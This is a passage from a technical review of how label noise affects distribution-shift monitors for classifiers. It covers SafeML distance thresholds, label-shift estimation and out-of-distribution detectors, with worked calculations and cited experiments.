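The estimate is 0 below the smallest distance in the calibration batches and 1 above the largest. Because it lies between 0 and 1, a developer can set a stricter limit near a school than on a motorway. The fit uses labels directly to determine which predictions were correct, so label errors in the calibration set also distort the curve.

The researchers used 100 features from the classifier's last layer, which was itself trained on labels, instead of raw pixels. They reduced these features to 11 and averaged the distances over them, which can hide a shift in just one feature. If the distance for one feature rises by 0.5 and the other ten don't change, the average rises by only 0.045.

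Three tests of the method used new pictures with fog and frost, with frost and snow, and with two kinds of blur. The method raised an alarm when it estimated an error rate above 50%. In total, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version raised 38 alarms, 12 of them false, and missed four bad batches. The Wasserstein version raised 50 alarms, 28 of them false, and missed three. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov version raised no false alarms with the corruptions used for calibration, but 7 of its 14 alarms were false with frost and snow. The curve evidently depends on the kind of shift, and developers can't calibrate it for shifts they haven't anticipated.

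The evidence doesn't consistently favour one distance. Aslansefat and colleagues judged Kolmogorov-Smirnov the most effective overall, but the 2022 experiments found no good threshold for it, and in 2023 it raised the fewest false alarms. Later work hasn't settled how closely distance tracks accuracy. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) adapted the approach to classifiers that run on quantum computers, comparing correct with incorrect predictions. Its best distance had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, but this was over only four datasets and wasn't statistically significant. The paper also reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

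### Monitors that compare the classifier's outputs

A simpler monitor compares only the classifier's predictions, not the features. Lipton and colleagues proved that this can detect label shift, a change in the class proportions alone. Under their conditions, the proportions of predicted classes change if and only if the proportions of true classes do. The comparison needs no labels, although training the classifier does.

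SafeML is poorly suited to detecting changes in class frequencies because it compares new data in each class only with reference data from the same class. If melanomas become three times as common but look the same as before, and the classifier recognises them perfectly, none of the per-class ECDFs should change. A monitor of the classifier's outputs would record three times as many melanoma predictions.

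Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested monitors of outputs on many other shifts, including noise, rotated pictures and deliberate attacks. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. Their best method applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the classifier's probability for each of the ten classes. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the method required a p-value below 0.5% in at least one of them. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each monitor detected, by the number of new items:

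| What the monitor compares | Needs labels to build? | 10 items | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Yes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only | Yes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Features from an untrained network | No | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | No | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

Class probabilities worked best at every sample size because they retain information that the predicted class discards. If the probability that a picture shows a truck drops from 99% to 60%, the predicted class is still "truck", but the probabilities have changed. With 10,000 items, though, features from a network with random weights did almost as well, and label errors cannot affect those features. These results are averages, and detection varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 items, the best method always detected strong noise but detected weak noise only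 10% of the time.

### Estimating the new class proportions

If the shift is a pure label shift, the classifier's outputs also reveal the new proportions of the classes. Let $u_j$ be the share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to class *j*, and $\pi'_i$ the unknown new share of true class *i*. Then

$$u_j=\sum_i \pi'_i\,C_{ij}$$

where *C* is again the classifier's confusion matrix. There is one equation per class, so a developer can solve them for the new shares.

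Suppose a spam filter flags 70% of spam and 2% of ordinary messages. When 10% of messages are spam, it flags 8.8% of all messages. If it later flags 36%, the new share of spam is (0.36 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 50%. Developers can then retrain the filter with more weight on spam, since it has become more common.

Lipton and colleagues assume that each class looks the same as before, that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the equations have a unique solution. The last assumption fails if the filter flags spam and ordinary messages at the same rate. If the two rates are close, the estimate is unreliable. For a filter that flags 30% of spam and 20% of ordinary messages, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimated share of spam. Developers measure *C* on held-out labelled data, so errors in those labels carry over into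 the estimated shares.

A rival method starts from the old class proportions, adjusts each new item's class probabilities to match them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing. According to *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), a 2020 version that first calibrates the probabilities outperforms the method of Lipton and colleagues. Calibration normally also uses held-out labels. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes both approaches as state of the art, but warns that they rely on a reasonably accurate classifier.

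Recent work mostly concerns uncertainty and speed. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) replaces the single solution with a range of class weights compatible with the observed counts, given chance variation in both the labelled and the new data. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates the proportions continuously as data arrive. Both methods still assume that each class looks the same as before. If a new camera makes ordinary moles look more like melanomas, the estimated proportion of melanomas will rise even if the true proportion has not.

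### Alarms for harm instead of change

A monitor can correctly detect a shift that doesn't reduce a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another. Their monitor raised an alarm, but accuracy didn't fall. They even detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, since the familiarity of an input doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe.

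To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish old data from new. They obtained labels for the items it scored as most typical of the new data and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new items. The check assumes that these labels are correct, and the original classifier may be less accurate on these items than on the new data as a whole.

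Newer monitors try to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes D3M, which relies on disagreement between models and is guaranteed to detect harmful shifts under certain assumptions. It is also designed to stay silent when a shift does no harm, and it doesn't need the training data after deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only when the model's average loss, a measure of how bad its errors are, rises too far above a baseline from calibration data. SafeML instead sets its threshold on a distance that may or may not track performance.

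## How wrong labels cause false alarms and missed shifts

In 2022, Farhad and colleagues wrote that SafeML assumes training labels have no uncertainty, and they left uncertain labels to future work. A limited search found no later test of this assumption. In 2023, Farhad and colleagues used datasets in which, as they point out, predictions are clearly right or wrong. Dunn and colleagues and Arshadizadeh and colleagues both list extensions of SafeML, including versions for time series and for regression (predicting a number instead of a class), but uncertain labels appear in neither list. The closest experiments, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, tested detectors that check one input at a time.

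Simple models of label noise still show what to expect. The figures below are derived from such models unless they come from a named experiment.

### Wrong labels in the reference set

SafeML sorts the training items by observed label and stores an ECDF of each feature for each class. Suppose that a share ρ of the items stored as class 0 really belong to class 1. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer Learning with Label Noise*, point out that under class-dependent noise the inputs with a given observed label follow a mixture of the true classes' distributions:

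$$F_{\text{ref}}=(1-\rho)F_0+\rho F_1$$

Now suppose that nothing has shifted and that the classifier assigns every new input to its true class. The inputs it assigns to class 0 then follow $F_0$, and their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the reference is

$$D=\sup_x\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_0(x)\rvert=\rho\,\sup_x\,\lvert F_0(x)-F_1(x)\rvert$$

Unshifted data are therefore at a distance of ρ times the gap between the classes. If the feature is normally distributed in both classes, with means two standard deviations apart, the gap is 0.68, and ρ = 10% gives a distance of 0.068. With a very large reference set, 0.068 is also the threshold that a buffer of 400 independent inputs should exceed by chance only 5% of the time. Here, at least half of unshifted buffers would exceed it. Larger buffers make this fault worse, although they normally make a monitor more reliable. With 1,000 inputs,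 the threshold falls to 0.043 and nearly every buffer raises a false alarm. With 120 inputs, the threshold is 0.124 and most buffers raise no alarm.

The share ρ can be much larger than the noise rate, especially for a rare class. In the earlier collection of 1,000 emails, only 3.8% of the labels were wrong, but 18 of the 98 emails labelled "spam" were ordinary messages. If the gap between the classes is again 0.68, genuine spam lies at a distance of 0.125 from the stored spam, enough for about half of the 120-item buffers to set off a false alarm. The stored "ordinary" messages are only 2% spam, so the same monitor would work well for that class.

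The same contamination can hide a real shift. Suppose that a share *s* of the inputs assigned to class 0 start to look like class 1, perhaps because the classifier has begun to miss items of class 1. The distance is then the gap between the classes multiplied by the difference between *s* and ρ:

| Share of inputs that look like class 1 | Distance from a clean reference | Distance from a reference with ρ = 10% |
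|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.068 |
| 5% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 10% | 0.068 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| 30% | 0.205 | 0.137 |

A 10% shift makes the new data match the contaminated reference exactly, so the distance drops to zero just as the classifier starts to fail. A developer could stop the false alarms by raising the threshold until unshifted data passed, but the monitor would miss shifts of up to 20%. Switching to another of the four distance measures wouldn't help, because they all depend on the gaps between the same two ECDFs.

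These figures are a rough guide at best because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the classifier recovers the true class, which requires other features because the classes overlap on this one. If it puts some class 1 inputs into class 0, those inputs partly offset the mislabelled items in the reference, and a classifier that mixed the classes exactly as the annotators did would produce no false distance. The second assumption is that the mislabelled items are typical of class 1. Annotators are more likely to mislabel items that resemble class 0, and those lie closer to the rest of the reference, so the actual false distance is probably smaller. SafeML also averages distances over features, and a feature that doesn't differ between the classes adds no false distance.

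### Cleaning the reference set or avoiding its labels

Developers can clean the reference set by paying people to check its labels. Confident learning reduces the number of checks, but it misses some errors and wrongly flags unusual examples. If the developer deletes the flagged examples, the reference set becomes too narrow and ordinary variety looks like a shift. Relabelling them is safer, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that in practice this can leave errors in place or introduce new ones.

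An ECDF needs far fewer items than a classifier does. A developer can therefore leave the training labels alone and build the reference from a trusted sample, a small set of items whose labels experts have checked with special care. A smaller reference set varies more by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. With *n* new inputs and *m* reference items, the 5% threshold is about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

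For 400 new inputs, that is 0.096 with 400 trusted items per class, 0.074 with 2,000, and 0.068 with a very large reference set. Having 2,000 per class is probably worthwhile if the monitor must detect small shifts.

Pooling the classes avoids the problem without any checking, because wrong labels move items between classes but don't change the collection as a whole. Yu and colleagues likewise point out that label noise has no effect on correcting for covariate shift, a change in the inputs. But pooling dilutes a shift within one class. If a class makes up 10% of the inputs and its ECDF moves by 0.1, the pooled ECDF moves by only 0.01, and a pooled monitor needs about 18,500 inputs for that shift to reach the 5% threshold. A separate monitor for that class needs about 185 of its items, or 1,850 inputs in total. A pooled monitor also reacts when the proportions of the classes change, even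 if the classifier handles every class as well as before.

A developer can also keep the classes separate but sort the stored items by the classifier's prediction instead of the label. Without a shift, stored and new items with the same prediction follow the same distribution, whether or not the predictions are right. The stored items must come from outside the training set, because the classifier may have memorised wrong labels there. However, the monitor then treats the classifier's existing mistakes as normal. If the classifier has always filed some letters as memos, those letters become part of the reference for memos.

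### Thresholds based on apparent mistakes

Wrong test labels can distort a threshold that depends on them, even when the reference data are clean. In 2022, for example, Farhad and colleagues based their initial threshold on the classifier's apparent mistakes.

Suppose a classifier with 98% true accuracy is tested on 10,000 items, and 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. About 196 correct predictions will have a wrong label, and about 196 wrong predictions will have a correct one. Half of the apparent mistakes are therefore correct predictions, which usually lie closer to the training data and pull the threshold down. The ECDF of this mixed group is the average of the two groups' ECDFs, so its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance cannot exceed the average of their distances. With the distances that Farhad and colleagues measured for their nearest-neighbour classifier,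 0.019 for correct predictions and 0.083 for incorrect ones, the threshold would be at most 0.051 instead of 0.083. Their classifier made more mistakes than the one in this example, and these figures ignore chance variation, but wrong labels would still lower the threshold and so cause more false alarms.

The more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are correct predictions marked wrong by bad labels. Farhad and colleagues trained a network that was right on 99.73% of traffic-sign pictures. If 2% of the labels were wrong, about 88% of its apparent mistakes would be correct predictions. The high accuracy also left too few mistakes to test SafeML, so the researchers removed one class of sign from training and treated it as unfamiliar, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. This change also makes the procedure less sensitive to label noise, since most of the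 mistakes are then certain to be real. With 2% wrong labels, the share of correct predictions among the apparent mistakes would fall from 88% to 44%.

Label noise also affects how Farhad and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the driving experiment, because they counted a batch as bad only if the classifier got all 120 items wrong. With three classes and 2% uniform noise, a wrong prediction matches the observed label 1% of the time. About 70% of truly bad batches would then contain at least one prediction that appears correct, so they would not be counted. A less extreme definition, such as at most 20% correct, would largely avoid this.

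The driving labels may have been uncertain. They appear to come from the driver's settings, which the researchers describe as a source of "plausible ground truth" rather than an accurate estimate of risk. If so, a dangerous driver stuck in slow traffic would still be labeled "dangerous" while driving much like a safe one.

Checking the apparent mistakes by hand is usually the remedy that takes the least work. In the example, reviewers would check about 400 of the 10,000 items and discard those the classifier got right. They shouldn't know which answer came from the classifier, because people tend to accept its suggestions, as crowd workers did in the audit of ten datasets. The check misses items on which the classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label, because these are counted as correct. If such items have something in common, the threshold won't reflect them.

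### The curve from distance to error rate

Farhad and colleagues built the calibration batches for their 2023 curve by drawing from a pool of correct predictions and a pool of incorrect ones. A batch with a target error rate of 50% takes half its items from each pool. If half of the "incorrect" pool is really correct, the curve gives an error rate of 50%, the level at which their tests raised an alarm, when the true rate is only about 25%. A batch drawn entirely from the "incorrect" pool is then really half right, yet the method assigns a 100% error rate to any distance larger than that batch's.

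More generally, let *h* be the share of the "incorrect" pool that is really correct and *g* the share of the "correct" pool that is really wrong. A batch with an apparent error rate *e* has a true error rate of

$$e(1-h)+(1-e)\,g$$

The 2023 experiment was much less vulnerable to wrong labels than this example, because fog and frost had reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 64%. At that accuracy, 2% wrong labels would cause only 3.5% of the apparent mistakes. The researchers corrupted the pictures to cover a wide range of error rates, but the many real mistakes also made the curve less sensitive to wrong labels. A developer who calibrates on ordinary test data with a strong classifier has few real mistakes, so wrong labels cause a larger share of the apparent ones.

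Farhad and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence isn't enough to establish trust, partly because it comes from the same data as the model and reflects that data's noise and biases. A distance curve calibrated with labels from the same source has the same noise and biases.

Instead of checking every item, the developer can check a random sample from each pool to estimate *h* and *g*, use the formula to correct the error rates, and refit the curve. With 200 checks in a pool where half the items are false mistakes, the standard error of *h* is about 3.5 percentage points. If half of the apparent mistakes are correct predictions, no calibration batch has a true error rate much above 50%, so even the corrected curve is unreliable for higher error rates.

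### Monitors of the classifier's outputs

A monitor that compares only predictions can use a badly trained classifier without raising extra false alarms. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the inputs haven't shifted, the outputs of any fixed function of those inputs haven't shifted either. This holds even if the function is a classifier trained on worthless labels. The reference outputs must come from held-out items, though, because a network's extra confidence about memorised training items could cause a false alarm.

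Noisy training labels can make real shifts harder to detect. Suppose that two classes are equally common and the first then rises from 50% to 60% of inputs. The share that a perfect classifier assigns to the first class also rises by ten points. If the classifier learned from labels that were wrong for 20% of each class, and it reproduces those errors on new inputs, the share rises by only six points. Detecting the smaller change takes about 2.8 times as many inputs. At 50% noise, the share doesn't change at all. If the labels confuse only two classes out of many, such as trucks and automobiles, the monitor becomes less sensitive to changes in their relative numbers but still detects changes in other classes.

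Lipton and colleagues give indirect evidence for this loss. They removed part of one digit class from the data used to train and validate an MNIST classifier, then tested whether its outputs differed on data with the full class. The test detected the difference more often when they had trained the classifier for longer, and it did much worse after one epoch of training than after five. Because they varied the amount of training rather than the label noise, the experiment supports the link between a better classifier and a more sensitive monitor but doesn't measure how much wrong labels reduce that sensitivity.

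That drawback is probably small if training stops before the network memorises the noise. A network can be 97% accurate despite 20% wrong labels, as in the earlier MNIST experiment, and its outputs would respond to a shift almost as strongly as if it had been trained on clean labels. Early stopping is less useful against systematic errors, which the network learns from the start. A developer who suspects such errors can monitor features from an untrained network instead, but this misses more shifts when there are few new inputs.

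### Exaggerated changes in class proportions

Wrong labels also distort estimates of the new class proportions made from a classifier's outputs. Noise in the held-out labels makes the classifier look worse at telling the classes apart, so the method of Lipton and colleagues overestimates how far the proportions must have moved to produce the new outputs.

Suppose that two classes are equally common, 10% of the held-out labels are wrong and the classifier is perfect. It appears to recognise only 90% of each class. If the true proportions change to 70% and 30%, the classifier assigns 70% of inputs to the first class. The developer solves

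$$0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.7$$

and gets *p* = 75%. The estimated proportions are 75/25 instead of 70/30. With balanced classes and uniform noise, the method multiplies every departure from an even split by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.25 here. An imperfect classifier gives the same result if its mistakes are independent of the label errors within each class. Once the first class makes up more than 90% of the new data, its estimated share exceeds 100% and the other share becomes negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which removes the impossible result but not its cause.

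The spam filter from the previous section is an example with unequal classes. It flagged 70% of spam and 2% of ordinary messages, but measured against the noisy labels in the collection of 1,000 emails, it appears to flag 57.5% and 3.5%. If it flags 36% of new messages, the estimated share of spam among new messages using the noisy rates is 60% instead of the correct 50%. A developer who reweighted the training data to match that estimate would give spam too much weight.

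When the proportions haven't changed, the method returns the proportions of the observed labels, which for the emails means 9.8% spam instead of the true 10%. It doesn't show a change when there is none, but it overestimates the size of real changes.

Yu and colleagues provide a correction under conditions that ensure a unique solution. For each class, take the ratio of its new share to its old share. If $\hat r$ is the list of ratios estimated from noisy labels and *r* the list of true ones, then

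$$r=T\hat r$$

In the 75/25 example, the estimated ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The first true ratio is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.4, which gives the correct share of 70%. The correction requires the transition matrix, which developers usually have to estimate. A developer who assumed 20% noise when the real rate was 10% would overcorrect to 65%. The derivation also assumes class-dependent noise, and human errors on CIFAR-10 don't fit that model.

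Measuring the confusion matrix on a trusted sample makes a transition matrix unnecessary but adds more chance variation. With 200 trusted spam messages, a recall of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving the equations can amplify slight errors in the confusion matrix. If half of the messages are spam and the developer overestimates the filter's recall by one point, the estimated spam share will be too low. The error is less than one point for the filter with 70% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, but 4.5 points for one with 30% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. A small trusted sample is therefore enough only when the classifier separates the classes well.

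Some theoretical results on robustness concern contaminated inputs rather than wrong labels. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum-likelihood estimates of the new class proportions tolerate a small share of foreign inputs in the new data, whatever those inputs look like. The analysis takes the classifier or the class descriptions as given, so it offers no assurance about a classifier or confusion matrix derived from wrong labels.

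### Error rates that change with the annotators

Sometimes user feedback or annotators who check a sample provide labels for new data. A monitor can then track the classifier's error rate directly and raise an alarm when it rises. But the measured error rate can also rise because the labels have become less accurate, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from a decline in the classifier.

With two classes and independent errors, the earlier formula for measured accuracy also gives the measured error rate. If the true error rate stays at 5% while the label noise rate rises from 5% to 10%, the measured error rate rises from 9.5% to 14%. With 1,000 labels in each period, that increase is about three standard errors, enough to set off most monitors. The measured error rate would also rise from 9.5% to 14% if the noise rate stayed at 5% and the true error rate doubled from 5% to 10%.

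Better labels can hide a decline in a classifier's accuracy in the same way. If the annotators improve and the noise rate drops from 10% to 5% while the classifier's true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the measured error rate stays at 14%, and a monitor that tracks it detects no change.

Even constant label noise delays detection. At a noise rate of 20%, the same doubling of the true error rate raises the measured error rate only from 23% to 26%, and detecting the change takes more than seven times as many labels as it would if the labels were correct.

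In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested both error-rate monitors and monitors that compare distributions. Adding 10% or 20% noise to artificial data streams did not noticeably change the detection delay or the number of false alarms. They attribute this to the noise being the same in the reference data and the later data. Their software could not add noise to only part of a stream, so they could not test a clean reference against noisy new data.

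The result therefore doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which the noise rate changes. It also doesn't rule out the delay predicted for constant noise, because the researchers measured delay in whole batches and would have missed a delay shorter than one batch. The paper doesn't specify whether the noise affected labels or features. If it affected only labels, it couldn't have changed the result for monitors that compare input distributions, because those monitors don't use labels.

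Changes in the noise rate are a realistic concern. In CIFAR-10N, the noise rate is 13.44% in one batch of images and 23.74% in another. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have an error rate of about 18% on the first batch and 27% on the second, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' and that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

Monitoring each class separately doesn't prevent the false alarms that wrong labels cause. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that an ordinary error-rate monitor can raise a false alarm just because the class proportions have changed. They instead track recall and specificity (the share of items outside a class that the model correctly leaves out). In their experiments, a monitor that tracked both, with a separate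 memory for each class, raised no excess false alarms under label shift. But wrong labels make measured recall depend on the class proportions, as with the perfect spam filter whose measured recall fell from 82% to 29% when spam became rarer. In that case, their monitor would raise the kind of false alarm they set out to prevent.

Their method for late labels also depends indirectly on label quality. Until an item's label arrives, they use the model's calibrated class probabilities in its place, so calibration errors bias the result. In the earlier example of calibration on noisy labels, a model with 97% true accuracy had an average confidence of 78%, so the monitor would estimate a 22% error rate for items without labels. If correct labels then arrived, the estimate would fall sharply, although the model had not improved.

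Developers have to measure the annotators as well as the model to tell apart the two explanations for a rising error rate. They can mix items with known answers into the annotators' work and track how often the annotators get them wrong. Detecting a rise in the noise rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 430 of these items in each period. Once developers know the noise rate, they can solve the two-class formula for the true error rate. The items take expert time to prepare, and they have to resemble the real work, or the annotators' error rate on them will be misleading.

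Having two people label some of the same items helps estimate label noise without known answers. If there are two classes and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of these items when each person mislabels 5%, and on 18% when each mislabels 10%. This method doubles the labeling needed for the shared items and misses any mistake that both people make.

Developers can also ask current annotators to relabel a fixed set of old items. If the new labels differ from the old ones more than in earlier rounds of relabelling, the labelling has changed, because the items are the same. The change may be intentional, for example if doctors have revised the definition of a diagnosis. In that case the new labels are correct, the classifier is out of date, and the alarm is justified.

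## Label noise and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

SafeML needs a buffer of inputs before it can compute a distance, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors work on one input at a time. They score how familiar each input looks and flag it if the score is too low. Many are "post-hoc": developers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it, so any effect of wrong labels on the classifier carries over to the detector. Researchers have tested these detectors, but not SafeML, with deliberately noisy labels.

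### Three scores for a single input

The simplest score is the classifier's highest predicted probability. If a classifier gives a picture a 97% probability of being a truck, the picture probably resembles the trucks in the training set. If no class gets more than 30%, the picture may show something else. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline for other methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The score can be misleading on its own. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave pictures of random noise an average score of 91%. The method still worked fairly well because real digits usually scored even higher.

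Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the test with digits and random noise, the AUROC was 0.90.

The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the classifier's internal features, written $f(x)$ for an input *x*. The developer averages the features of all training items labelled *c* to get a centre $\mu_c$ for that class. A covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how widely items spread around the centre of their own class in each direction. The distance to the nearest centre is then

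$$D(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

With a single feature, this is the distance to the nearest centre divided by the standard deviation. (Lee and colleagues use the negative square of *D*, which ranks inputs in the same order.)

The third score is the distance to the nearest training items. In the version that Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) describe in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, the detector scales each item's list of features to length 1 and measures how far the new input lies from its *k*-th closest training item:

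$$d_k(x)=\lVert u(x)-u_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $u(x)$ is the scaled list for the new input, and $u_{(k)}$ is the one for that training item. Setting *k* above 1 prevents a single odd training item from making a strange input look familiar.

The Mahalanobis score uses the training labels a second time, after the classifier has learned from them, to sort the training items into classes.

### How wrong labels move class centres and widen spreads

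The effect of that second use is easy to calculate for one feature. Take two equally common classes with centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and swap 20% of the labels at random. Of the items now labelled as the first class, 80% lie around 0 and 20% around 4, so the centre moves to 0.8. The variance grows from 1 to

$$1+0.2\times0.8\times4^2=3.56$$

which is a standard deviation of 1.89. The second class changes in the same way, and its centre moves from 4 to 3.2. The scores of four inputs change as follows:

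| Position of the input | Distance with correct labels | Distance with 20% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| −4, an outlier on the far side | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| −1, an ordinary item of the first class | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 0, the true centre of the first class | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2, halfway between the classes | 2.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who flags everything more than three standard deviations from a centre would catch the outlier at −4 with correct labels but miss it with swapped ones. Resetting the threshold to the distance that 5% of familiar inputs exceed solves this problem, because the outlier is beyond that distance with either set of labels (about 1.8 with correct labels and 1.3 with swapped ones). But with swapped labels, no threshold can flag the input halfway between the classes without also flagging the ordinary item at −1, because the halfway input now looks more familiar than that item. With correct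 labels it looked less familiar.

The swapped labels stretch the spread only along the line between the two classes, so an input four standard deviations away in some other feature still scores about 4. Many unfamiliar pictures probably differ from the training set in many features at once.

Because the classes share one covariance matrix, label errors in two classes also affect scores for the others. Suppose there are ten classes and annotators swap 20% of the labels between trucks and automobiles only. The shared standard deviation along the line between those two classes rises from 1 to 1.23. An unfamiliar image 4 units from the frog centre in that direction then scores 3.3 instead of 4, even though every frog is labelled correctly.

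According to the earlier formula, uniform label noise narrows the gap in highest predicted probability between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but does not change their order. With ten classes and 20% noise, a well-fitted network's highest probability falls from 100% to 80% for a familiar input and from 50% to 41% for an unfamiliar one. The familiar input still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 50 points to 39, so errors in the network's probabilities are more likely to reverse the order.

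These calculations assume that wrong labels don't change the features. But Al Azad and Ibrahim plotted the features of networks trained at several noise rates, and the class clusters became looser and more mixed as noise increased. This change also affects the distance to the nearest training items.

### Twenty detectors on 396 classifiers

To measure the combined effect, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained image classifiers on 22 sets of labels, four of them clean, six with real annotation errors and twelve with artificial errors. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (once with its hundred classes and once with twenty broader ones) and the part of Clothing1M that has checked labels. For each set with real errors, they made two artificial counterparts with the same noise rate, one with uniform noise and one with class-dependent noise that had the same transition matrix as the real errors.

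They trained three kinds of network on each of the 22 sets of labels, three times each with different random starting points. They saved each network twice, once when its validation accuracy was highest and once at the end of training, giving 22 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers. They ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each classifier. The unfamiliar inputs came from seven other datasets, including house numbers, satellite images and pictures of food. The test labels were always clean, so the results reflect damage to the classifier and the detector rather than errors in the evaluation.

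With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC over all models fell by more than 0.05. The next table gives the best AUROC that four of the detectors reached with real annotation errors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
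| Nearest training items | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Highest probability | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

GRAM, which did best overall, records how strongly internal features occur together at several depths of the network and checks whether a new input stays within the range seen for each class. The other leading detectors also measured distances between internal features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that such distances depend more on the picture's appearance and less on the classifier's prediction, which label noise makes unreliable. One distance-based detector did no better than the rest. It may discard too much, because it reduces each class to a single average of only the training items that the classifier gets right.

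These figures are best cases, each taken from whichever of 18 classifiers gave the highest AUROC. A developer couldn't make that choice without a collection of the unfamiliar inputs. The selection also makes the figures uneven, which may be why the Mahalanobis score appears to do better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%. The best detection method also depends heavily on the type of network. GRAM and a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers did well on ResNet18, a standard image network, but their AUROC often fell below 0.5 on the other two types.

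The kind of label noise affected detection even when the noise rate and the classifier's accuracy were about the same. Most detectors performed best with real annotation errors and worst with uniform ones. Uniform errors lower the network's confidence everywhere, while real ones lower it mainly for certain classes and hard images. The researchers therefore recommend uniform noise as a worst-case test, since anyone can generate it for any dataset. However, real errors were worse for some detectors. On Clothing1M, the detector based on the highest predicted probability had a best AUROC of 0.74 with uniform noise and 0.66 with real errors.

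Stopping training early helped nearly all the detectors, as it helps accuracy, but other common adjustments didn't. Some detectors shift each picture slightly to make the classifier more confident, which tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when labels are clean. As the noise rate rose, automatic tuning increasingly set the shift to zero.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained these networks further on half the bird species in one photo collection, or half the aircraft models in another, and used the other half as unfamiliar inputs. Uniform label noise again lowered the AUROC, whether the unfamiliar species or aircraft were easy or hard to tell from the familiar ones.

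### Mistakes that look like unfamiliar inputs

Part of the drop in AUROC comes from the classifier making more mistakes, even if the detector works just as well as before. AUROC is an average over familiar inputs, so it splits exactly into a part for inputs that the classifier gets right and a part for those it gets wrong. If *a* is the classifier's true accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

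where $A_{\text{right}}$ compares only correctly classified familiar inputs with the unfamiliar ones and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares only misclassified ones. Suppose that $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.93 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5. The AUROC is 0.91 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.80 for one with 70%, although neither part has changed.

An $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.5 is realistic. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the highest probability had a median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of about 0.5 across all their classifiers, so it typically separated misclassified familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones no better than chance. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more: GRAM, the two versions of the Mahalanobis score mentioned above, and one that combines the classifier's outputs with a distance. The other 16, including the distance to the nearest training items, had medians of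 at most 0.55.

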